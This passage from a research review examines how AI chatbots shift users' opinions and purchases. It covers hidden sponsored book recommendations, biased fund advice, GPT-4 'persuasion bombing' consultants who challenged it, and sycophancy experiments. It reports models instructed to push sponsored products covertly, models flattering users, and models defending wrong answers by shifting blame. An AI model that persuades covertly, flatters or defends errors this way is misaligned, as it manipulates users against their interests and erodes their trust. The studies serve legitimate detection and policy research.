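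The slant was mainly what this report calls emphasis framing. A user watching for pushy rhetoric would have found about as much in the neutral chatbot's answers as in the biased ones. To detect the bias, the user would have had to ask which considerations were missing. The analysis doesn't prove that the difference in emphasis caused the changes in the budgets, because the chatbots also gave direct feedback on how to divide the money, and 48% of participants asked for a chatbot's opinion.

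### Spoken conversations about feminism

Chatbots without a political instruction can also move opinions, as the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment did. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found a similar shift in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views instead, and everyone answered the question again. The researchers instructed one version of the assistant to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and another to maintain that it had gone too far, and gave a third no position. They did not instruct any version to persuade.

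Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" version moved 0.96 points towards its position, and people who talked to the "too far" version moved 0.38 points towards "too far". The version without an assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This looks like latent bias, but the experiment covered only one topic and one model, which has since been retired. Frantzi and colleagues caution that feminism carries strong social norms, so some participants may have given the answer they considered acceptable.

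Participants rated the two opinionated versions about equally persuasive, although one had moved opinions about two and a half times as far as the other. The versions differed in ways participants could have noticed. The "too far" version addressed the user's own reasons in 92% of its conversations with people who agreed with it, but in only 25% of those with people who disagreed, and it changed the subject more often. Participants also felt less in agreement with this version and enjoyed it less.

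The study also examined sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to adopt or praise the view its user already holds. The study's broad definition included softening a disagreement until it no longer challenged the user. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied this definition to the transcripts and found sycophancy in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the version. Users in sycophantic conversations felt more agreement with the assistant, enjoyed the exchange more and rated it as more persuasive. But their opinions did not change reliably more or less than those of other users.

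Frantzi and colleagues conclude that users' satisfaction may mask the assistant's influence. A pleasant conversation could leave someone with no reason to look for a slant, but the experiment did not test this, because it did not ask users whether they had noticed one. The finding that sycophancy had no effect on opinions is also uncertain. Fewer than one in ten conversations lacked sycophancy, and the confidence interval for its effect, roughly −0.54 to 0.44 points, includes effects as large as the whole shift produced by the version without an assigned position.

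### Warning people that the assistant is biased

Many users don't notice a slant on their own, and telling them about it may not protect them from its influence. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before the writing task and debriefed others immediately after it. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings had worked in research on misinformation.

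Published accounts describe the warning differently. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, saying they told people "to be careful" because the AI was going to be biased, or had been. The article itself refers to a warning about misinformation. Science News compares the message to the disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The difference matters because someone who expects mistakes will look for false statements, and a one-sided argument may contain none.

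Even a user who has been clearly warned about bias has to work out how far the suggestions are moving her and correct her opinion by the right amount, which is difficult. A debriefing is even harder to use, because she has already written an essay in her own name and can't easily tell which of its ideas she would have had anyway. Williams-Ceci suggested that warnings may need to appear next to the biased suggestions, while they are influencing the user. The search experiments partly support this, since alerts on the results page weakened the effect of a biased ranking.

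A different kind of warning did reduce an assistant's influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. Some believed, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade the participant of the economists' view with whatever arguments, tone and style would work best, but not to fabricate evidence.

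Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another saw a general notice about bias. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities, and Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X. One of these two groups saw a stronger warning that added facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. Republicans in that group read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler, and Democrats read that he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The warning also included a photograph of him with a leading politician from the party they opposed.

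| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the rejected belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| General notice about bias | 1.17 | 2% (no reliable effect) |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning clearly reduced how far people's views moved, but the size of the reduction is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 16% to 40%. People who had just read that the chatbot was biased against their party still moved almost three-quarters as far as people who saw no message. The warning had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% of those who saw no message abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

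### Why one warning worked and the other did not

The two experiments differ in several ways, and the general notice in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment provides the most useful evidence on which differences mattered. Participants who read it had the same kind of conversation with the same chatbot, but were persuaded as much as people who read nothing. The task alone therefore can't explain why the partisan warnings worked. The notice, printed in full in the preprint (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*), told people to treat the chatbot's answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". But it also said that ChatGPT's training data were diverse and that its developers worked to reduce bias, so some readers may have found it more reassuring than alarming.

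People who saw the partisan warnings learned which way the chatbot leaned and had a political opponent to resist. Knowing the direction of the bias lets a user know which arguments to doubt. Naaman says the researchers warned people that the autocomplete AI was biased, but he does not mention telling them which side it favoured. The partisan claim seems to have mattered more than the facts and photographs about Altman, because the warning without them reduced persuasion almost as much.

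The task may still have contributed. A chatbot that contradicts someone's belief is openly trying to change it, and participants could answer back in each of the three rounds. Those who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. An autocomplete suggestion continues the user's own sentence, and a user who distrusts it can't argue with it. She can refuse it, but in the first autocomplete experiment people who refused every suggestion shifted anyway.

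Political identity could also explain why the warnings worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the extra argument as motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to defend the position they prefer. They thought some participants might instead make less effort or dismiss the evidence, but found little sign of either. If party loyalty is the main cause, similar warnings may do little on topics unrelated to party, such as which water filter to buy.

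### Resistance without discrimination

A useful warning would make people resist a slanted answer more than a fair one. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment can't show whether its warning did this, because every participant's chatbot had the same instructions. No version of the chatbot argued for falsehoods or presented both sides evenly.

The study's design gives strong reason to doubt that the warnings helped participants tell whether the chatbot was biased. Democrats and Republicans read opposite claims about the same chatbot, and in both parties the warnings made people more likely to say afterwards that it was biased against them. Someone who saw only the Democrats' answers could have concluded that the warning helped them detect a right-wing slant, but the Republicans' answers would have been equally good evidence of a left-wing one. The debriefing told participants that research on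 the direction of such biases was still inconclusive.

A Republican who supports rent control might read a warning that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue against rent control, the more common position in his own party. If he used the warning to judge the argument, he should find it more credible, because a left-leaning source has no obvious reason to make it. Yet the warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers accounted for whether a participant's belief matched the party's usual position. This suggests that people applied the warning to the chatbot regardless of what it argued.

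DiGiuseppe and Robison describe the lost persuasion as a drawback, since the chatbot was correcting misconceptions, but some resistance was arguably reasonable. The chatbot had instructions to be truthful but also to select the most persuasive arguments, so even an accurate answer was likely to be one-sided. A careful user might well accept its facts without accepting its conclusion. However, the participants did not know about these instructions, and the warnings would not have helped them work out which considerations the chatbot had left out.

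The strongest warning also made participants less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20) and slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general (d = −0.10). If the chatbot is usually right, a warning that makes people avoid it could leave them worse informed, even if it protects them from an occasional slanted answer.

### Labels that identify an AI author

Some lawmakers have proposed a simpler measure, a label saying that an AI wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so that the messages could change people's opinions. One group read that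 an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about a fifth. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Only older participants were reliably less persuaded by a message with the AI label than by one attributed to a human expert.

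The label described the model as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of AI, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have a different effect. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that people may accept logical, evidence-based messages whoever wrote them, so labels could matter more for personal stories.

Earlier studies of such labels gave mixed results. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. This result may differ from that of Gallegos and colleagues partly because they measured how far opinions moved, not how persuasive people judged the arguments to be. These two measures can diverge, as they did in the spoken conversations about feminism.

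Labels do seem to affect belief in images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied fell by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations when the images were labeled. A photograph is evidence that something happened only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made the image removes most of its value as evidence. Learning who wrote an argument for paying college athletes, by contrast, doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

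A label can also make people distrust accurate text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubted labeled headlines even when they were true or written by a human. The label seems to have made people more skeptical overall, not better at telling true headlines from false ones.

An "AI-generated" label adds little for chatbot users, because they already know that an AI is writing the answer. But they may learn from a "Sponsored" label that somebody paid to influence what they read.

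## A shopping assistant with hidden sponsors

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought adverts to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. A banner next to an answer is easy to recognise as an advert, but an assistant that recommends products can also promote a sponsor within the recommendation, by describing the sponsor's product more warmly than the others.

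In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether shoppers notice this. Their two preregistered experiments measured influence, noticing and naming in the same people, which few other studies have done.

### Choosing an e-book

The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers secretly designated one in five of the books each person saw as sponsored, at random, so people who chose purely by taste would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A higher rate is evidence of steering, even though the choice of a book has no correct answer.

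One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four asked a chatbot, which showed the five books that best matched each request, including one sponsored book. For the second group (placement), the chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. For the third (persuasion), it wrote the descriptions itself and was instructed to push readers strongly towards the sponsored book and never reveal this. The fourth group used a similar persuasive chatbot, but read a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. For the fifth, the chatbot was instructed to persuade without raising suspicion. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, chosen at random: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2.

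Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who answered yes picked out the books the system seemed to favour.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
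| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Position alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% could be due to chance, and the placement-only chatbot did not do reliably better than the search page. Order mattered more in the election experiments by Epstein and Robertson, perhaps because most of their participants knew little about the candidates, while a regular reader can judge a book's description against her own taste.

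The chatbot instructed to persuade led about 34 more readers in 100 to a sponsored book than the placement-only chatbot did, but only 22 in 100 noticed any bias. Even if it steered everyone who noticed, at least 12 in 100 must have been persuaded to choose a sponsored book without noticing. The same calculation can't show this for the concealing chatbot, which steered about 14 extra readers in 100 while 15 in 100 reported bias, although the readers it steered and those who reported bias are unlikely to be the same people.

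All five models steered readers when told to persuade. The share of readers who chose a sponsored product ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models and conclude that the current generation of models shares this ability. The results support that conclusion insofar as every model could steer readers, but with only about 80 readers per model in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed real differences in how well they did it.

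### How the detection score works

Detection accuracy combines noticing and naming. A reader who reported no bias scored zero. Anyone else's score was the percentage of the books they named that really were sponsored, so a reader who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. In the persuasion condition, 22.3% noticed bias and 80.1% of what they named was sponsored. Multiplying the two gives 17.9%. (In some other conditions, the product differs slightly from the published score because the researchers averaged across models.)

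Most failures occurred because readers did not notice the bias. Readers who reported no bias account for 77.7 of the 82.1 points between the score of 17.9% and a perfect score. Wrong answers from readers who did report bias account for the other 4.4.

But the 80.1% comes from just 90 people. The researchers did not ask the others to name a book, and some of them might have been able to. A reader could easily notice that the chatbot was more enthusiastic about one book and not call this bias, because she had asked it to recommend a favourite. If the researchers had asked everyone which book the chatbot favoured, and only then whether they thought it was biased, they would have separated people who missed the difference from people who noticed it and thought it innocent.

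The score is also lenient because it doesn't penalise omissions. A reader who saw four sponsored books over several requests and named only one would score 100%.

The experiment had no completely fair chatbot, but the placement-only version comes close, and 10.7% of its users reported bias. Taking this as the false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity score (d′) of about 0.48 for open persuasion and 0.19 for concealed persuasion. Users could therefore tell open persuasion from neutral descriptions to some extent. But they reported bias in the concealing chatbot only 4 percentage points more often than in the placement-only one, which could be due to chance.

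Salvi and colleagues do not report whether readers who noticed the bias chose sponsored books less often. In the search and political chatbot experiments, people who noticed a bias still followed it, so the bias may also have influenced the 22.3%.

### What the chatbots wrote

The researchers identified eleven strategies in the chatbots' descriptions, six that promoted a book and five that played one down. They had three language models label every description and counted a strategy as present only when all three agreed. On a sample of 75 descriptions, these labels closely matched those of two human readers.

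| Strategy in the persuasion condition | Difference between sponsored and other books |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 points |
| Linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | +65 points |
| Unverifiable claims about critics' or readers' praise | +43 points |
| Using popularity as a selling point | +33 points |
| Claims that the catalogue showed to be false | +3 points |
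| Caveats and warnings | −55 points |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 points |

Sponsored books also received descriptions averaging 67 words longer. Much of this is emphasis framing. A chatbot can give one thriller a vivid paragraph and another a single dull line without writing anything untrue. But the claims about praise went beyond the information in the catalogue, so framing in the strict sense doesn't explain all of the influence.

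Readers were more likely to choose the sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot played down the alternatives. Caveats about the other books were the strongest predictor, followed by flat descriptions of them and then links to the reader's own tastes. Superlatives didn't predict readers' choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book received them. The chatbot adapted its strategies to each conversation, so these associations don't prove that the caveats caused the choices. For example, a reader who already liked the sponsored book might have prompted the chatbot to describe the others less favourably.

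If playing down the alternatives does matter most, a shopper looking for a sales pitch is likely to miss the persuasion, because a caveat such as "some readers found the pacing slow" sounds like honest criticism. To detect it, she would have to notice that the chatbot criticised four books but not the fifth.

### Why concealment cost the chatbot influence

Concealment reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 points and made the bias harder to detect, probably because the same features that persuaded readers also revealed the bias. When told to be subtle, the models described sponsored and other books more evenly. The gap between them fell from 65 points to 33 for personal recommendations, from 55 to 38 for caveats, and from 42 to 8 for flat descriptions. The instructions also asked for descriptions of similar length, but those of sponsored books were still 29 words longer.

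After the researchers adjusted for the strategies and for the length and style of the descriptions, less than 2 points of the 20.5-point difference remained. This estimate is imprecise, and the true remainder could be more than 10 points, but it is consistent with the idea that the concealing chatbot persuaded less because it promoted the sponsored products less forcefully.

Concealing the persuasion did not clearly produce more sponsored choices for each report of bias. Compared with placement alone, open persuasion produced about three extra sponsored choices for every extra report of bias (34 to 12), and concealed persuasion produced about three and a half (14 to 4). A company that feared complaints more than lost sales might still prefer concealed persuasion, because it increased sponsored choices while reports of bias barely rose.

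### Why the "Sponsored" label did so little

The label and warning nearly doubled detection accuracy, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.6 points to an increase of 1.1, so the label may have helped somewhat, but most of the chatbot's influence remained. The comparison is slightly weakened because the researchers ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the other two in February, so they did not assign people to the labelled and unlabelled chatbots at the same time.

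Strangely, only 39.9% of readers reported bias, even though they were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and the books themselves had labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the label but didn't apply it when judging the chatbot. Alternatively, some readers may not have considered open promotion to be bias. In either case, 35.1% probably understates how many knew which books had sponsors.

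Knowing which book was sponsored gave readers little to act on. Even if they discounted the sales pitch, they still had to compare that book with four others that the same chatbot had undersold. Measured by the same strategies, the chatbot's behaviour was almost unchanged with the label, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The fuller alert in Epstein and colleagues' search experiments worked better, perhaps because it directed people to pages supporting the other candidate. Readers in the book experiment had no such alternative, because the researchers asked them not to look the books up online. Their choices therefore don't count as automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition. In an ordinary shop, a "Sponsored" label might prompt some customers to read independent reviews, but the experiment can't show how much that would help.

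The partisan warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment may have worked because they told people which way the chatbot leaned. The "Sponsored" label was more specific, since it identified the exact product, yet it had no reliable effect. Knowing the direction of a bias may not be enough unless people also have a reason to resist it, such as a political opponent behind the message, and few readers regard a publisher that advertises as an opponent.

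### The book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 in cash. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had sponsors, and let everyone choose again.

| Condition | Kept the book before the debriefing | Kept the book after it |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
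| Persuasion with label and warning | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuasion with concealment | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Before the debriefing, no difference between conditions was statistically significant. Because readers persuaded by the chatbots gave up their books no more readily than anyone else did, Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had genuinely convinced them. The debriefing changed few decisions. In the persuasion condition, 26 people switched from the book to the cash and 5 switched the other way.

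One could object that a chatbot has done little harm if it steers a reader to a book she still wants after learning about the sponsor. The objection is a good one in this experiment, because the researchers took the books from lists of readers' favourites and assigned sponsors at random among the five best matches for a request. On average, the sponsored book therefore suited the reader about as well as the other four.

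The choice between book and cash is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. Almost two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, though every book cost at least $2.99, so "genuine conviction" is a strong description of the group. The 26 people who switched to cash after the debriefing were about one in six of those who had kept their book, a larger share than the overall drop of 5 points suggests. Participants also decided before reading the book, when the chatbot's praise could still have been inflating its value, so asking whether they enjoyed reading it would have been a better test.

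Outside the experiment, sponsorship is not random. A seller may pay to promote a product because it has a high profit margin or sells poorly on its merits, and a customer who never learns about a better alternative can be satisfied with a worse one. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine how an assistant can steer people to a worse product without saying anything false. The assistant asks mainly about the feature on which the sponsored product excels. Someone buying a laptop might truthfully answer that she wants a light one, and never get to mention that battery life matters more to her. The assistant then recommends the laptop that best fits her answers, even though another would suit her better.

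In an experiment described in the economics publication ProMarket, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which most of 23 language models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when an instruction nudged them to do so. The test didn't measure whether anyone would have bought the ticket.

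People may examine a pension or a car more carefully than a free e-book, so the 61.2% could be too high for expensive purchases. But advertisers could match products to customers, which might make persuasion more effective. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a chatbot that researchers built to choose adverts based on the conversation. For example, a request for a quick weeknight dinner could suggest that the user is a working parent.

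### Investment advice with a measurable cost

To measure the cost of bad advice, researchers need a choice in which one option is clearly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) created one at the University of Bayreuth for *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants decided how much of a fixed income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. One fund charged 2 units per payment plus 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per payment plus 3% of the final value.

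If an investor pays in x units each period, the first fund returns 0.91 × (x − 2) and the second 0.97 × (x − 6), each multiplied by the same growth in the index. The first fund is better for payments of up to 66 units and the second for payments of 67 or more, whatever the index does. An investor could have checked this by expressing the fixed fee as a percentage of her payment and adding the final fee. For a payment of 15 units, the total is about 22% for the first fund and 43% for the second. Because the evidence against bad advice was on the screen, following that advice was much closer to an ordinary commission error than choosing a sponsored book was.

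Some investors chose without advice. Others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. In tests without these instructions, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time. In a third condition, investors learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Other groups took advice from human participants who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

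| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Good advice from the first chatbot raised this by about 24 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by about 29. If a chatbot promoted each fund half the time, investors would choose the better one about 61% of the time, slightly less often than without advice. The chatbots also influenced choices more than ordinary participants did, whether the advice was good or bad. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors consulted a professional.

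Disclosing the bank's interest made almost no difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosure raised the share of good choices by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Investors knew that the bank had a stake, but not which fund would earn it the bonus, so they had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which fund to suspect. The book experiment told participants which options were being promoted and still found no reliable effect on choices.

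Bad advice also misled people who would probably have chosen well alone. Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy alone protects people. But many of these investors may not have understood the problem. Among those who paid in less, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, which is worse than guessing. Both no-advice figures make sense if people picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happens to work for large payments, and a chatbot could easily talk people out of a rule they could not justify.

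Choosing the wrong fund reduced the investment's final value by about 2% for someone paying in 100 units per period, and by about 26% for someone paying in 15. A chatbot could truthfully tell the person paying in 15 units that the second fund had the much lower management fee, and leave out that the fund would take 6 units of each payment before investing the rest. In real money, either mistake cost participants less than 10 pence on average, so they had little incentive to do the arithmetic, but the same percentages would be a serious loss on a pension.

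The experiment did not measure how many investors thought the advice was slanted. Investors did rate how much the advice had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the chatbots an average of 3.39 and the ordinary participants 2.83, which agrees with the chatbots' larger effect on choices. As groups, then, investors had some sense of how much their adviser had influenced them, but less sense of whether it had influenced them toward the better fund. Investors with the first chatbot rated their satisfaction at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically reliable, so some of them may have sensed that something was wrong, but on average even the badly advised investors were fairly satisfied.

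## Questioning the assistant about its analysis

Someone who suspects that an assistant's answer is slanted can ask the assistant about it, which isn't possible with a list of search results. The patient with the favourable summary of the drug trial could ask why it plays down the people who stopped taking the drug. But asking helps her detect the slant only if the assistant would reply differently about a fair summary. If it defends every summary, or apologises for every summary, she can't tell from its reply whether hers is slanted.

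### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick, examines such challenges among employees of Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 244 consultants took part, and Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output. If these 72 were among the 244, about seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, although some may have checked the company's figures themselves.

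The researchers logged every exchange (4,339 prompts) and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Consultants validated its output by fact-checking, exposing flaws and pushing back, according to Ferrazzi and Smith in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. Walsh reports that GPT-4 first answered a challenge with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments, until the conversation resembled a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested.

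The researchers sorted the tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included displays of careful calculation and apologies that treated an error as minor. In one reply, the assistant shifted the blame to the user by writing "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and favourable comparisons. Appeals to emotion included using "we" and telling the consultant "You are correct in your assessment".

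These categories are so broad that almost any reply to a challenge would fit at least one of them. A consultant who asks for a justification should expect figures, and an assistant should defend a correct recommendation. Persuasion techniques also did not distinguish the biased chatbots from the neutral one in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. To show that GPT-4's rhetoric is a sign of a bad answer, researchers would have to compare its replies to consultants who challenged good recommendations with its replies to those who challenged bad ones.

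That comparison also requires knowing which recommendations were bad. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but Downes (2026), a commentator on education and technology, doubts that the exercise had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's judgement, and that the study used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer assistants may respond differently.

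The study can't show that pushing back led consultants to worse decisions. Randazzo told Walsh that people either become persuaded or are "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. That is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment. The consultants chose whether to challenge GPT-4, and those who did may have received weaker analyses to begin with. Their persistence may also have been as much a result of GPT-4 sticking to its answers as a cause of it, because a consultant who gets a satisfactory reply has no reason to ask again. Researchers could settle both questions by randomly assigning half the consultants to challenge the output and comparing the two groups' recommendations.

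### How detail and confidence affect belief

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a long, apologetic defence might work. In the experiment, 304 Americans rated how likely factual claims were to be true and how far they agreed with statements of opinion. They set a slider between 0% and 100%, read an AI response and set the slider again. The slider could not rest at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. The responses differed in how many facts, statistics and citations they contained and in whether their tone was tentative, moderate or highly confident.

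Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also moved the slider towards the AI's position, but they led fewer people to switch sides. GPT-4's replies to the consultants combined extra data with apologies, so they may have come close to the most persuasive combination of detail and tone. However, Wu and colleagues tested single responses, not replies to a challenge. The added detail was also evidence, at least for the factual claims, and a reader who changes her mind after seeing a statistic and its source may be reasoning well.

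The experiment roughly tested whether participants could name the AI's position by asking them, after each response, which side it had taken. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, and Wu and colleagues found that they had often misread it, even though the responses openly supported or opposed a statement. A summary that only leaves out some of the evidence gives readers much less information about which side it favors.

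### Replies that follow the wording of the question

Assistants can also back down too easily. Laban and colleagues found in 2024 that asking "Are you sure?" can make a language model abandon a correct answer. This is a form of sycophancy, and it makes a changed answer as hard for users to interpret as a defended one.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, and the assistant withdraws 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 20 of its 80 right ones. It is more likely to withdraw a wrong answer (60%) than a right one (25%), so a withdrawal is some evidence of an error. But 20 of the 32 withdrawn answers were right, so a user who treated every withdrawal as proof of an error would be mistaken most of the time.

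Many challenges also include the user's own claim, such as "I think the side effects matter more than that." *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested how the wording of such a claim affects a model's answer. The study gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, each with a short, indisputable answer. The models answered each question first without a suggestion from the user, then with a correct one, then with an incorrect one. The suggestions had 21 different wordings. In some, the user claimed expertise or was "very sure". In others, the user attributed the answer to a friend, an article or ChatGPT, or said the response was for an important project.

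All 14 models did better with correct suggestions and worse with incorrect ones. The most influential wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. The next most influential wording attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. A suggestion had the least influence when the user was "not very sure" of it. It made little difference whether users claimed expertise, threatened to evaluate the response or told the model not to let them down. Accuracy varied by no more than 2 points within each of these categories.

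Some of the 29-point fall may not be sycophancy. If a user says what "we" think and then asks what "we" think, repeating X is arguably the literal answer. Another version began with the same sentence but ended "What do you think the answer is?" It must have lowered accuracy by at most 16 points, since the expert wording had the second-largest effect. Changing "we" to "you" in the question therefore reduced the fall by at least 13 points.

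The "we" wording also made models most likely to replace their own wrong answers with a user's correct one. It made them more agreeable in general without changing how well they told good suggestions from bad. This matches the distinction between response bias and discrimination in people. When a user challenges a summary, the assistant's agreement may therefore reflect how she phrased her objection more than whether it was sound.

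Larger models adopted wrong suggestions less often. But all the models in the experiment have downloadable weights, several are very small, and none is among the strongest systems. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested models including larger commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They stated an opinion in each prompt and asked a yes-or-no question about it, on topics ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle. They report that models adjusted their answers to fit the prompt even on factual topics.

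Factual questions probably understate the problem for framing, because a model asked for a country's capital can stick to the single correct answer, and there is no such answer for how much space a summary should give to side effects. Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found stronger effects of authority and social pressure partly because their questions were open to dispute.

### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis

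A user can slant the conversation before the assistant has written anything. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who were convinced of a wrong diagnosis. They had GPT-4o-Mini play the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a benchmark based on the American medical licensing examination. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient favoured one of the wrong options, stressed the symptoms that fitted it and played down the rest. The patient still included the contradictory information, so the bias was a matter of emphasis.

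Six models each held a three-round conversation with the patient and then chose one of four options.

| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with a biased patient | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 points |
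| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 points |

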